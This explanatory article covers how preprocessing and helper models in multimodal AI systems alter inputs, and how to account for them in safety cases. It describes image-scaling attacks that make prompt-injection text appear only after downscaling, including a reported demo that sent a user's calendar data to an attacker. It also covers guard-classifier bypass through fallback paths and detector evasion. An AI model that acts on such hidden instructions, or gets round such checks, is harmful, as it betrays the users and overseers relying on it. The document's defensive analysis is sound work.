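# Preprocessing and helper models in multimodal AI: testing them and accounting for them in a safety case

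## What happens to an image, a recording or a document before the model reads it

A multimodal AI model takes in pictures, sound and documents as well as typed text. The main model, the large one that produces the answer, seldom receives a file as the user uploaded it, because other software handles the file first. Some of that software does preprocessing, which means fixed operations such as decoding or shrinking a picture. The rest consists of helper models, which are smaller trained models that transcribe speech, recognize printed text or determine whether a request may go through.

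These steps matter to anyone who writes or judges a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a hospital that wants an assistant to sort referral letters might use test results and a plan for human checks to argue that the sorting is safe enough. If the tests covered only the main model, the value of their results depends on what the other components do to a letter before it reaches that model.

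### A photograph

A photo of a street sign is stored on a phone as a compressed file, so the service first decodes it into a grid of coloured dots called pixels. It may also convert the format and turn the picture upright. Then it often shrinks the picture, because a larger one takes more computation.

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, explains how the service resizes images. The service covers the image with squares 28 pixels wide, and each square counts as one token, the unit in which a model takes in its input. On the standard tier, an image may use at most 1,568 tokens, and neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels. The service therefore shrinks a 1920×1080 pixel screenshot to 1456×819. It then adds blank pixels at the right and bottom until both sides are multiples of 28.

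OpenAI divides images into squares 32 pixels on a side and lets developers choose a level of detail. At high detail, its GPT-6 Astra model accepts at most 2,500 squares, so a 2048×2048 image is shrunk to 1600×1600. At the default setting, GPT-6 Astra receives that image at full size, while the older GPT-5.4 receives the 1600×1600 version. A developer who switches between these models and leaves the default setting alone therefore also changes the size of the image the model receives. The file's name and metadata don't affect the answer in either case.

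*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) describes the steps from image to answer. After preprocessing, tokenization cuts the image into patches. A vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers that describe their content, and projection converts those numbers into the form the main model uses for words. The main model then processes the image and the question together and produces an answer.

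Screening can happen before the main model runs, after it, or both. A guard classifier is a helper model used to decide whether to block an input or an output. Some systems arrange several in a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious items to a stronger one. Blocking can be narrow. For example, OpenAI rejects pictures of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs.

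### A scanned letter

A scanned letter can be processed the same way as the photo. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075×1520 pixels, which is within the edge limit, but it would use 2,145 tokens, so Anthropic shrinks it to 924×1307, removing about a quarter of the pixels. By default, this happens without notifying the developer. Developers can turn on a setting that rejects oversized images with an error message, but it does not work for PDF files, whose pages the service converts to images at sizes the developer cannot control.

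When the letter is a PDF, the model can receive its text as well as images of its pages. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that the service makes an image of each page, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement, and developers can set how much visual detail the page images keep. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini models since Gemini 3 receive the PDF's embedded text along with page images, which the service scales down to at most 3072×3072 pixels.

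If a letter was typed and exported, the text extracted from the file is normally its exact wording. A scanned letter is a picture, with no text until a text-recognition program identifies the characters from their shapes. Many scanners run such a program and store its output in the file as an invisible layer. The main model may then receive both the picture and the recognized text, which may not match.

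Small differences in a file can change how it is processed. In the Claude app, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the model analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Adding one page to a 100-page PDF therefore stops the model from seeing a stamp on page 3. OpenAI and Anthropic both extract the text from Word files and drop embedded images. For spreadsheets, OpenAI reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary.

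Intermediaries add their own processing steps. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, uses a model's own PDF handling where it exists and a separate engine where it doesn't. When its text-recognition engine extracts text and pictures from a PDF, OpenRouter keeps all the text but forwards at most eight pictures. A hospital that buys access through such an intermediary has a component in its system that the model's maker may never have tested.

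### A voice message

Sound also needs to be decoded, and often compressed. According to the April 2025 version of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, the Gemini API lowers the audio's data rate, merges all channels into one and represents each second as 32 tokens. A call recording with one speaker on each channel would therefore reach the model as a single mixed track. The model takes in the sound itself, and Google's *Audio understanding* lists telling speakers apart and detecting emotion among the model's uses.

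Other systems convert speech to text first. OpenAI's *Voice agents* sets out a choice of designs:

- In a chained pipeline, a helper model transcribes the message, a text model works out the answer, and another helper model speaks it.
- In a speech-to-speech session, one model takes in the audio directly, reasons and replies aloud.
- With GPT-Live, a live model handles the conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend.

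A system that feeds sound directly to the main model may still produce a transcript, for display or for the record. OpenAI explains in its reference pages for speech-to-speech sessions that a separate recognition model writes this transcript, and tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript read "I had otoo accident" while the main model correctly replied about an auto accident. *Gemini Live API*, a developer's post on Google's forum, reports a worse case. The developer said "My wifi doesn't work", and the screen showed "My wife isn't well", although the main model answered about the wifi.

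This is a version mismatch, in which the user, a guard classifier and the main model receive different versions of the same input. In the wifi call, for example, the main model worked from the sound while the screen showed a different sentence. Two anecdotes are enough to show that this happens, but not to estimate how often.

OpenAI suggests the chained pipeline for developers who want to run policy checks on the text before the agent responds. The check and the agent then use the same transcript, so one transcription error affects both. In a speech-to-speech session, the main model receives audio, so a check on the transcript examines text the model never received. The check may also come too late, because OpenAI runs transcription in parallel with the response and either can finish first.

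One remedy is to have the main model write the transcript in a separate request. In OpenAI's examples, this cost 3 to 5 times as much as the ordinary transcriber when the model processed only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it processed the full conversation.

### What the components do, and how each can fail

It helps to sort components by what they do to an input, because that largely determines what can go wrong.

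| Role | Examples | By accident | By design of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the input | Decoding, resizing, merging audio channels | Small print or a faint voice disappears | A file's visible content changes during processing |
| Translates it into another form | Text recognition, transcription, tokenization, encoding | A wrong word replaces the right one | The translation contains something no person would read or hear in the original |
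| Judges or routes it | Guard classifiers, routers | A harmful item passes, a harmless one stops, or a file goes to the wrong handler | A disguised item gets the verdict or the route that the attacker wants |

When resizing removes a line of small print, no later component can restore it, and the main model may answer fluently from what is left. Changes that remove nothing can also lower accuracy. Schild and de Melo took 1,000 pairs of images and questions from five benchmarks and varied the images without changing what they showed. Adding white space around the picture lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Adding white space that extended the picture in one direction lowered it by 5 to 18%, even though this produced fewer tokens. They attributed the difference to the unusual shape. The models were older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over, but an evaluator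 could repeat the method on a current system.

Translation errors are harder to notice because the output can look perfectly normal. A reader of the transcript would probably question "otoo" but would have no reason to question "My wife isn't well". A component can also lose meaning while getting every word right. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that audio moderation usually transcribes first and so discards hostile tone, urgency and background sound. A guard classifier that reads only the words will miss a threat conveyed only by the speaker's voice.

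Judging components decide what happens to the content without changing it. Evaluators measure a guard classifier's miss rate, which is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless inputs the system blocks. The failures of a router, a helper model that decides which other component handles an input, can be harder to notice. If it mistakes one file type for another, as the small model that sorts Gmail attachments could, the file may skip the check that would have caught it. Fixed rules can also route inputs, as the 100-page limit in the Claude app does.

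Some components belong in more than one row of the table. OpenAI's spreadsheet step removes spreadsheet rows and also gives the main model a model-written summary, so an evaluator has to look for both missing data and wrong statements about the remaining data.

### Accidents and attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, catalogues deliberate attacks on AI systems and explicitly excludes design flaws that cause inaccuracy without an attacker. A safety case has to cover both attacks and design flaws, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

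Testers can estimate the rate of accidental failures from a representative sample. OpenAI, for example, advises testing voice recognition across accents, background noise, language switches, names and numbers. The estimated rate does not apply to attackers, because they choose their inputs. A component that fails on one ordinary input in 10,000 may be fine for a letter-sorting service, but an attacker who finds a failing input can send it every day.

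Attacks also differ in what they exploit. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a component misreads it. In a standard example, a vision system classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. Prompt injection is text in outside content that a model follows as if it came from its user or developer. For example, a scanned letter might contain a sentence asking any AI system to mark the letter urgent, and the assistant does so. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks that the user types in directly.

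The two problems need different remedies. In the letter example, the text recognition worked perfectly, and improving it would only deliver the sentence more reliably. The fix has to lie in how the main model treats outside text or in what the system allows that model to do. With an adversarial input, the component itself is at fault. The two problems can also occur together, because an image can show different text after a service shrinks it, as researchers have demonstrated on production systems.

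### Does a result for the main model hold for the system?

Suppose a developer types thousands of harmful requests into the main model, which refuses nearly all of them, and then sells a voice product built as a chained pipeline. The test supports a safety claim about typed requests. For spoken requests, the claim also depends on the transcriber producing text that the main model would recognise as harmful, which the test did not check. The safety case therefore needs to address whether a claim tested on the main model can hold if an earlier component fails.

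Zhu and colleagues found that their guard classifier, with 7 billion parameters, was better at spotting harmful prompts than Qwen3-Omni, a general model with 30 billion. The guard averaged 86.4 and Qwen3-Omni 62.8 on the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that helper models are the weak point because they are smaller and cheaper and often see only part of the input.

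The guard's lead was 45 points on images but only about 5 on text and 2 on audio, so the average overstates its lead on text and audio. The guard had also trained on data from several of the collections that supplied the tests. More importantly, the scores measure accuracy on fixed benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how either model would do against someone who keeps adjusting an input until it gets through.

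A proper test of the hypothesis would give attackers the same task, access and budget against the helper model and the main model, and compare how often they succeed against each. Even if attackers succeeded less often against the helper model, the safety case would need to address that model separately, because the main model cannot refuse a request that the helper model has changed into something else.

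## Listing the components and stating what is assumed of each

An assistant's main model may come from one company, its transcriber from another and its phone app from a third, while the customer supplies the scanner. Each company knows its own part, so someone has to list all the components before anyone can test the system properly or base a safety argument on the results.

Take a fictional assistant that works for Ruth, who manages rented flats. Tenants send photos of leaks, landlords write letters that she scans, and callers leave voice messages. The assistant takes in all of these, can read her calendar and can send email in her name. Its developer wants to make two claims:

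- The misuse claim: the assistant does not materially help anyone cause large-scale harm.
- The hijacking claim: content from strangers cannot make the assistant act against its user.

Helping someone "materially" means giving them a real advantage over what they could do without the assistant. Acting against Ruth means doing something she did not ask for and would refuse if asked, such as sending her calendar to a caller. Even tenants she knows well count as strangers, since anyone could write under a tenant's name.

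### Drawing up the list

The developer can build the list in four steps:

1. Trace every type of input from the place where it enters the system to the main model, and trace the answer back out.
2. Record each component's version and its owner, meaning whoever can change it.
3. Record which version of the input the user, each guard classifier and the main model receive.
4. Mark each component whose failure would break a safety claim.

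Tracing inputs through the system works better with real files than with an architecture diagram, which may be out of date. A tester can send one photo through the system, save a copy wherever one component hands over to the next, and compare the copies. Files on either side of a known limit, such as a maximum page count, need separate traces. Anything the assistant fetches is also an input. For example, a stranger can send a user a calendar invitation, and its text may reach the main model without the user uploading anything.

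The finished list for Ruth's assistant might look like this:

| Component | Owner and version | Job | Claims at risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo library in the phone app | Assistant's developer, 2.3 | Shrinks photos before upload | Both | Visible text changes or disappears |
| File router | Assistant's developer, build 118 | Sends each file to a handler | Both | A file skips the input guard classifier |
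| Text recognition | Supplier A, 5.1 | Turns scans and photos into text | Both | A misreading hides a harmful request or a stranger's instruction |
| Transcriber | Supplier B, "latest" | Turns voice messages into text | Both | A misheard message changes what the assistant does |
| Input guard classifier | Supplier C, May 2026 | Judges text before the main model receives it | Both | It passes a harmful item |
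| Main model, with its tokenizer and image resizing | Model provider, dated version; resizing version unknown | Answers and chooses actions | Both | It answers a harmful request or follows a stranger's instruction |
| Output guard classifier | Model provider, version unknown | Judges replies | Misuse | It passes a harmful reply |
| Email and calendar connector | Assistant's developer, 1.4 | Carries out actions | Hijacking | It sends an email that Ruth should have approved |
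| Reply formatter | Assistant's developer, 3.0 | Sets line breaks and fonts | Neither | Replies become harder to read |

The entries "latest" and "unknown" are themselves findings. Supplier B can replace the transcriber overnight, and the developer's test results would then apply to a component no longer in use. The developer can ask for a fixed version, or retest on a schedule and accept some risk between tests.

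The third step deserves its own table, because that is where version mismatches show up:

| Input | Ruth | Input guard classifier | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Full-size photo | Text recognized in the photo | Shrunken photo |
| Scanned letter | Page image | Recognized text | Page image and recognized text |
| Voice message | Recording | Transcript | Transcript |
| Calendar invitation | Title and time | Nothing | Full entry, including notes |

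In this design, the input guard classifier never receives images, so it cannot detect a harmful request that an image conveys without words. Nothing checks the notes in a calendar invitation. The guard classifier and the main model receive the same version of the input only for voice messages.

For the fourth step, the direction in which a component fails matters. The *Best Practice Guideline* issued in December 2020 by ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, gives the example of a steering lock that should engage only when the car is standing still. If the speed-processing software reports zero while the car is moving, the lock may engage and leave the driver unable to steer. If it reports movement while the car is parked, the lock stays open. Engineers therefore mark only the false zero as unsafe.

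Similarly, when Ruth's guard classifier blocks a harmless letter, she loses time but neither claim fails. In a hospital, the same false refusal could delay a patient's treatment. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a guide to safety documents for industrial equipment, states that nobody can classify a failure as safe or dangerous without knowing the application. Supplier C therefore cannot classify failures for the developer.

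Because prompt injection can pass through components that work correctly, the developer should also mark every component that carries strangers' content.

### What is easy to leave out

A list of components can look complete because the system's boundary is too narrow. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest that reviewers ask whether a safety case holds only because of a narrow boundary. For a multimodal assistant, reviewers can check for this in at least three places.

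Libraries inside client apps are easy to miss when the trace starts at the server. If the phone app shrinks Ruth's photo before upload, the server logs record the small version as the original. If Ruth dictates with her phone's keyboard, the phone transcribes her speech and the assistant receives the text as if she had typed it, so the list omits the transcriber that produced the input.

The customer may run their own components. Ruth's office scanner could add an invisible text layer to each page, and her email service could remove attachments or rewrite links. The developer has no control over either and probably doesn't know their versions. The developer can still state an assumption, such as "scanned files contain no text layer", and have the assistant check that it holds or discard the layer.

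Fallback paths run when the usual component is slow, unavailable or unable to handle a file. Suppose the assistant sends a recording straight to the main model whenever the transcriber takes too long. The guard classifier, which reads only text, then has nothing to check. If this happens once in 1,000 messages, a test with 500 randomly chosen messages has about a 61% chance of missing the path. An attacker who can make the transcriber fail can trigger this path every time. Testers can find such paths by switching off each component in turn and recording where the input goes.

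### How other industries handle bought-in parts

Makers of factory equipment, cars and railway signals also build safety-critical systems from parts that other companies designed. According to The 61508 Association, the manufacturer of a part knows how it fails but not how it will be used. The integrator, who builds the system, knows the use but usually doesn't know the part's internal design.

IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, addresses this by requiring a safety manual for every part that claims to comply. For hardware, the manual lists the ways the part can fail and estimated failure rates. For software, it covers matters such as interfaces, the required environment, the safe state the software enters after certain failures, and its designers' assumptions. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, part of a specification for industrial communication,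 also requires instructions for configuring and testing a device.

Many parts also come with a certificate, but the standard doesn't require one, and a part with a certificate but no manual doesn't comply. The 61508 Association warns that a certificate may describe a best case, and tells buyers to check that it matches their hardware and software versions. A benchmark score on a helper model's product page has much the same weakness, because it may come from another version of the model, or from clean recordings when the system will receive noisy ones.

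The Association's checklist for safety manuals has 22 items. Several would make useful extra columns in Ruth's inventory:

- the uses for which the supplier intends the component
- functions that the integrator must not use for safety purposes
- restrictions on operating conditions
- where to report failures

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part designed without knowledge of the final vehicle. The supplier must assume what the vehicle will require, design to those assumptions and write them down. The written conditions include assumptions of use, which must hold in the surrounding system for the part's safety claim to be valid. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip's safety documentation, says that the system integrator must verify and fulfil all assumptions of use.

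According to ZVEI, the integrator checks that the supplier's assumed safety requirements match the real ones and that every assumption of use holds. If the check fails, the part is unsuitable or the integrator must add further safety measures. The integrator must also deal with functions the system does not need, for instance by making sure they stay switched off. If Ruth's main model also accepts video, the developer should disable video or trace it like any other input.

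For Ruth's assistant, some assumptions of use might read:

- Transcriber: each recording contains one speaker, in a language the supplier tested. The developer checks the language and the number of speakers before relying on the transcript.
- Input guard classifier: it receives the same text as the main model. The developer compares stored copies of both after every release.
- Main model: the system marks strangers' content as such. The developer tests this for each input type, including calendar invitations.

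The first assumption will fail as soon as two tenants leave a message together, so the developer also has to decide what happens then. The assistant could, for example, show Ruth the message and take no other action.

The railway industry also has a rule about what a supplier's evidence can support. EN 50129 is the European standard for the safety of electronic signalling systems. Its new edition, published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), has separate clauses on pre-existing items, generic and specific safety cases, and dependencies between safety cases. The 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) also lists a clause on managing "safety-related application conditions", the railway counterpart of assumptions of use. In the safety case template of CRR, Ireland's railway regulator, a generic case for a product can support the case for a particular project, but only the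 project's own case can support acceptance. By the same rule, even an excellent safety case for Supplier B's transcriber would not show that Ruth's assistant is safe.

### Component safety cases for AI models

Customers of AI developers rarely get documents like these. Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers do not provide component safety cases, and recommend that they start. They reached this view in August 2026 after trying to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published.

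The trial concerned RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, which wanted to write product code with an AI agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played safety experts and decision-makers. They started from Google DeepMind's argument that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, could not lead to severe harm inside Google.

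RobotCorp could not use that case, for three reasons. It covered only deployment within Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. It also addressed only severe harm, which an earlier review took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Finally, its authors and reviewers had raised objections that nobody had resolved.

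The team therefore had to design RobotCorp's own controls, and could not gather enough evidence for them in the time available. They changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. They also limited the planned safety claim to three months and one configuration. Moving from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would require new validation before the agent could merge code again.

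Barrett and colleagues recommend that model developers give customers three things:

- the conditions under which the safety claim holds, and what the customer must do to meet them
- known failure modes and routes of attack at the model's boundary
- capability test results, tied to an identified configuration, that help customers judge how capable an adversary their controls must withstand

One role-play about one model and one kind of risk cannot show that component safety cases would prevent accidents. But the first two obstacles did not depend on the role-play. The scope and harm threshold of Google DeepMind's case don't match RobotCorp's needs, as anyone can check by comparing them.

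A developer may be unable to foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Suppliers of car parts face a similar problem and handle it by stating their assumptions. But car parts usually have narrower uses, and a list of assumptions for a general-purpose model could become too long or too vague to check. Barrett and colleagues also expect that arguments that a model cannot cause harm will stop working for the most capable systems. They know of no component case that relies on the model being aligned.

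Helper models seem easier to start with. A transcriber has one main job, and its supplier could list the languages, accents and recording conditions it tested. Until suppliers do so, the assistant's developer has to work out the conditions from its own tests.

### Contracts for components that sometimes make mistakes

ZVEI assigns no probability to a fault in ordinary software and asks only whether the fault violates a safety requirement. That doesn't suit a transcriber, which gets some fraction of its inputs wrong, and a larger fraction on a bad phone line. Researchers who work on cars and aircraft have developed contracts for such components, each stating what the component guarantees and under which conditions.

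*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a component's operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy and night". For each situation, the contract records how often the component has succeeded and how much uncertainty remains. With the default settings, the estimated success rate is (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), and the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (trials + 2). The added numbers keep a few results from producing an extreme estimate. For example, the paper's data include only one truck in fog at night, and it went undetected. The method gives a success rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, while simple division would give 0%.

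They tried this on an object detector and a large set of driving images. Across all conditions, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22. The estimated detection rate for those conditions is (5 + 1) ÷ (22 + 2), or 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.083, about 1,000 times the uncertainty of the overall estimate. The sample is small, but a detector with a true detection rate of 65% in such fog would be very unlikely to find only 5 of 22 people unless the misses were closely related, for instance because many of the 22 appeared in the same few pictures.

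The developer of Ruth's assistant could keep similar records for text recognition, with separate figures for clean print, faxes and handwriting. An overall accuracy of 98% would not be very reassuring if most of the errors were in handwritten letters and most of Ruth's landlords wrote by hand.

The number of situations grows quickly. Five kinds of document, four languages and three levels of image quality make 60, many of them with hardly any data. The method also counts old results as heavily as new ones, so the developer should start new records after a supplier changes the model. Herd and colleagues say the framework does not cover novel or adversarial conditions that are not among the situations. The records would therefore be of little use in arguing for the hijacking claim.

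Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS only on single components. The guarantee of an earlier component could in principle serve as evidence for an assumption of a later one, but they leave that to future work. A developer cannot yet cite their results as evidence that contracts for text recognition, a guard classifier and a main model would be compatible, let alone use them to calculate a failure rate for the whole assistant.

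Perception contracts connect a component's errors to the safety of the system around it. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define them, a contract gives, for each true state of the world, a set of readings that the component may return. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every environment the contract covers, the component's actual reading falls within the set.
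- Correctness: whichever reading in the set the controller acts on, the system stays safe.

Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another, and the contract allows readings from 18 to 23 metres. Conformance means that the camera system never reports a distance outside that range, such as 25 metres, and correctness means that the car still brakes in time if the camera system reports 23. The contract therefore allows errors as long as the rest of the system can handle them.

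A car on the road has only the reading, not the true state, so Miao and colleagues reversed the contract. Their software estimates which true states could have produced the reading and acts as though the riskiest of them were real. They tested it in 54 simulated driving scenarios, all of which were safe with perfect perception. With real detectors and no correction, the nine clear-weather scenarios were still safe, but the 45 with fog or rain were not. The software made 33 of those 45 safe, and the drives took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the estimated set, so conformance had failed. On test data not used to build the contract, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

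*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses two systems that use several stages of perception, one for landing an aircraft and one for flying a drone through gates. Its method can also find conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes contracts that estimate the error in a reading from the reading itself, so that later components can compensate for it.

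Ruth's assistant could borrow the idea of acting safely under every plausible reading. If a transcript reads "do cancel the plumber" and the recording could also be heard as "don't cancel the plumber", the assistant should ask Ruth before it sends anything. But defining a set that contains every plausible version of a sentence is much harder than defining one for a distance error, which is a number. Even in the simulator, the correction failed whenever the truth fell outside the set, and an attacker would look for messages that put it there.

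## Image resizing: when the user and the model see different pictures

Ruth sees a tenant's photo at full size, while her assistant's main model receives a smaller copy. Both nearly always show the same thing, such as a leak under a sink. But shrinking a picture discards or blends most of its pixels, which can make small print vanish or make text appear that Ruth could not have read at full size.

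### Why shrinking can change a picture

If a service shrinks each side of a picture to a quarter of its length, each 4×4 block of pixels becomes a single pixel. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15, while area averaging takes the mean of all 16.

Area averaging turns a block of 15 white pixels (brightness 255) and one black pixel (brightness 0) into a single pixel of brightness 239, which is still almost white. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one pixel from the block, so it gives either 255 or 0. If every block is like this one and the sampling copies the black pixel each time, the small picture is entirely black, although 94% of the original was white.

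Resizing can distort ordinary pictures in a similar way. Suppose a picture has stripes that repeat every 3 pixels, and the service shrinks it by copying every fourth pixel. The stripes in the small picture also repeat every 3 pixels, but those 3 pixels span 12 pixels of the original, so the stripes look four times as far apart as they really are. Engineers call this aliasing. To avoid it, a system has to take at least two samples per repetition of the finest pattern, or smooth away the fine patterns before sampling.

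To shrink an image, most software places a small window around each sampling point and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside it, with those near the centre counting most. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) identified this combination of sparse sampling and unequal weights as the root cause of attacks on resizing. The share of pixels that affect the result is at most (window width ÷ shrinking ratio)². For a window 2 pixels wide, this limit is (2 ÷ 4)², or 25%, at a fourfold reduction and 4% at a tenfold reduction.

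Two of the three image libraries examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow's, kept the window at a fixed width for the common methods. The third, Pillow, widened the window as the reduction grew so that every pixel contributed, except in nearest-neighbour sampling. Two developers who both choose "bilinear" resizing can therefore get different protection, depending on the library.

### From mislabelled animals to hidden instructions

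Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) first demonstrated the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing*. They made pictures that looked like sheep to a person but turned into wolves when shrunk. Image recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled them as wolves, in Baidu's case with a score of 0.94 out of 1. The pictures the classifiers received did show wolves, so a better classifier would have given the same answer. All four companies acknowledged the problem, and three said they were fixing it.

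A year later, Quiring's team showed manipulated pictures to 36 people. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the manipulations once the reduction was more than fivefold. For Pillow's two smoother methods, they always spotted the hidden picture. The team's attacks on area averaging fooled the classifier every time, but they had to change so much of the original that the hidden picture was always visible.

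For systems that could not switch resizing methods, Quiring and colleagues built a filter that uses neighbouring pixels to repair the influential ones before resizing. The better of its two versions restored the correct label for at least 99.6% of the attack images and hardly affected the labels of unaltered images.

Preventing an attack doesn't reveal that someone attempted it, so the next step was detection. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compared known detectors with new ones on test sets in which half of the images were manipulated. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best new detector made no errors. When it changed only a small area, the best detector was right 90% of the time and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless images, which would be about 1,000 a day for a service that receives 100,000 harmless images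 daily. One earlier detector did no better than chance in either test.

The ranking changed once attackers knew which detector they faced. The detector that had made no errors, which looks for regular traces across the image, fell to 62% accuracy or less. Quiring and colleagues expect detectors that compare the image with a repaired or rescaled copy to hold up better, at least when the attack replaces the whole picture. They base this mostly on how those detectors work and on their 2020 tests. They recommend using both kinds of detector together, alongside prevention.

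In all of this work, the worst outcome was a wrong label, but an assistant that can send email can do more damage. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes pictures in which the text of a prompt injection appeared after shrinking. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's address. If this happened to Ruth's assistant, the hijacking claim would be false.

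The firm reported successful attacks on several other products:

- Google's Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model behind it
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

The calendar theft also depended on a second weakness. The assistant reached the calendar and the email account through a connector that, by default, approved every action without asking the user, so it could carry out the instruction that resizing had delivered. A confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the email. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the picture, and Vertex AI Studio showed only the full-size version, so even a careful user of either tool would not have seen the picture the model received.

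Trail of Bits showed that these products could be attacked in 2025 and believes that many others could be too, but it gave no success rates. A tester needs to try the current versions before drawing conclusions about them.

### How much depends on the size

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect changes with image size in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They asked four models to describe each of 300 pictures with hidden text, first at 512×512 pixels and then after shrinking. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the text in the small version but not in the large one.

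| Size after shrinking | Average success | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 58.75% | 54.3% to 62.7% |
| 128×128 | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
| 224×224 | 6.85% | At most 10.7% |
| 336×336 | 5.60% | At most 10.7% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from the winter of 2025–26, so all four are older than the leading models of late 2026.

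Zhao and colleagues call the 64×64 setting a stress test. Main models usually receive far larger images, and the limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish are all well above 1,000 pixels a side. Very small versions are more likely elsewhere in a system, such as in thumbnails or the input to a lightweight guard classifier. Zhao and colleagues developed their 300 pictures with the 64×64 version in mind and used the same pictures at every size. The low rates at 224 and 336 pixels therefore apply only to those pictures, and other attacks could have higher rates.

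A model can also report a hidden instruction without obeying it. The study placed the pictures on web pages and had two agents, AI systems that click and type on their own, work through the pages. The agent based on Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden text in 68% of cases and took an action that served the attacker in 4.00%. For the GPT-4o agent, the figures were 30% and 3.67%. In the baseline condition, the agents took harmful actions in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases, respectively.

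With 300 cases per condition, that means 12 harmful actions against 7 for one agent, and 11 against 5 for the other. Differences this small could be due to chance. The evidence that hidden text reaches the model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can control an agent. Still, a 4% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can send Ruth a new letter every day.

### When different pictures become identical

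Resizing can also erase a difference that the user can plainly see. A block of eight black and eight white pixels has the same average wherever the black ones are, so area averaging turns many different blocks into the same pixel. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this kind of loss to make pairs of pictures with different correct answers. In one pair, the first picture has three marks and the second has two, but the resized files are bit-for-bit identical.

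When asked how many marks there are, the model must treat both pictures alike, so on average it will be right half the time. More reasoning, a second look at the same input or a larger model cannot change that. If a share *k* of the pairs in a test are of this kind, no model can score above 1 − *k*/2. For example, if 10% of the pairs are of this kind, the maximum score is 95%. A guard classifier that works on the same shrunken copy has the same limit.

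They examined 20 resizing configurations and found that such pairs could be made for 17, including area averaging. They then built 45 pairs for three openly available models. All 45 became identical after resizing, while none of the 147 control attempts did. For the 18 pairs on which they also measured the models' scores, the two images' scores were exactly equal.

Such pairs are probably rare in ordinary use. Photos seldom arrive at a suitable size, and of 200 benchmark images that the researchers resized to fit, only 8 gave a pair with clearly legible marks. Cakiroglu and colleagues did not measure how many everyday errors have this cause. For a safety case, the result mainly means that a developer cannot assume a strong enough main model will notice whatever Ruth can see.

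### Comparing the remedies

The available remedies protect against different problems.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse large images instead of shrinking them | Changes made by the service's own resizing | A phone app or the model provider may still shrink the image | Users must resize or crop their photos |
| Area averaging or another anti-aliased method | Attacks that rely on a few influential pixels | Some hidden text survives, and different pictures can become identical | Slower resizing and some blur |
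| Preview of the model's actual input | Users notice missing or added content | Users may not look, and unattended systems have no user | An extra step, and the developer needs access to the input |
| Comparison across sizes | Text that appears only in small versions | The detector misses some attacks | Up to ten versions of each image to check |

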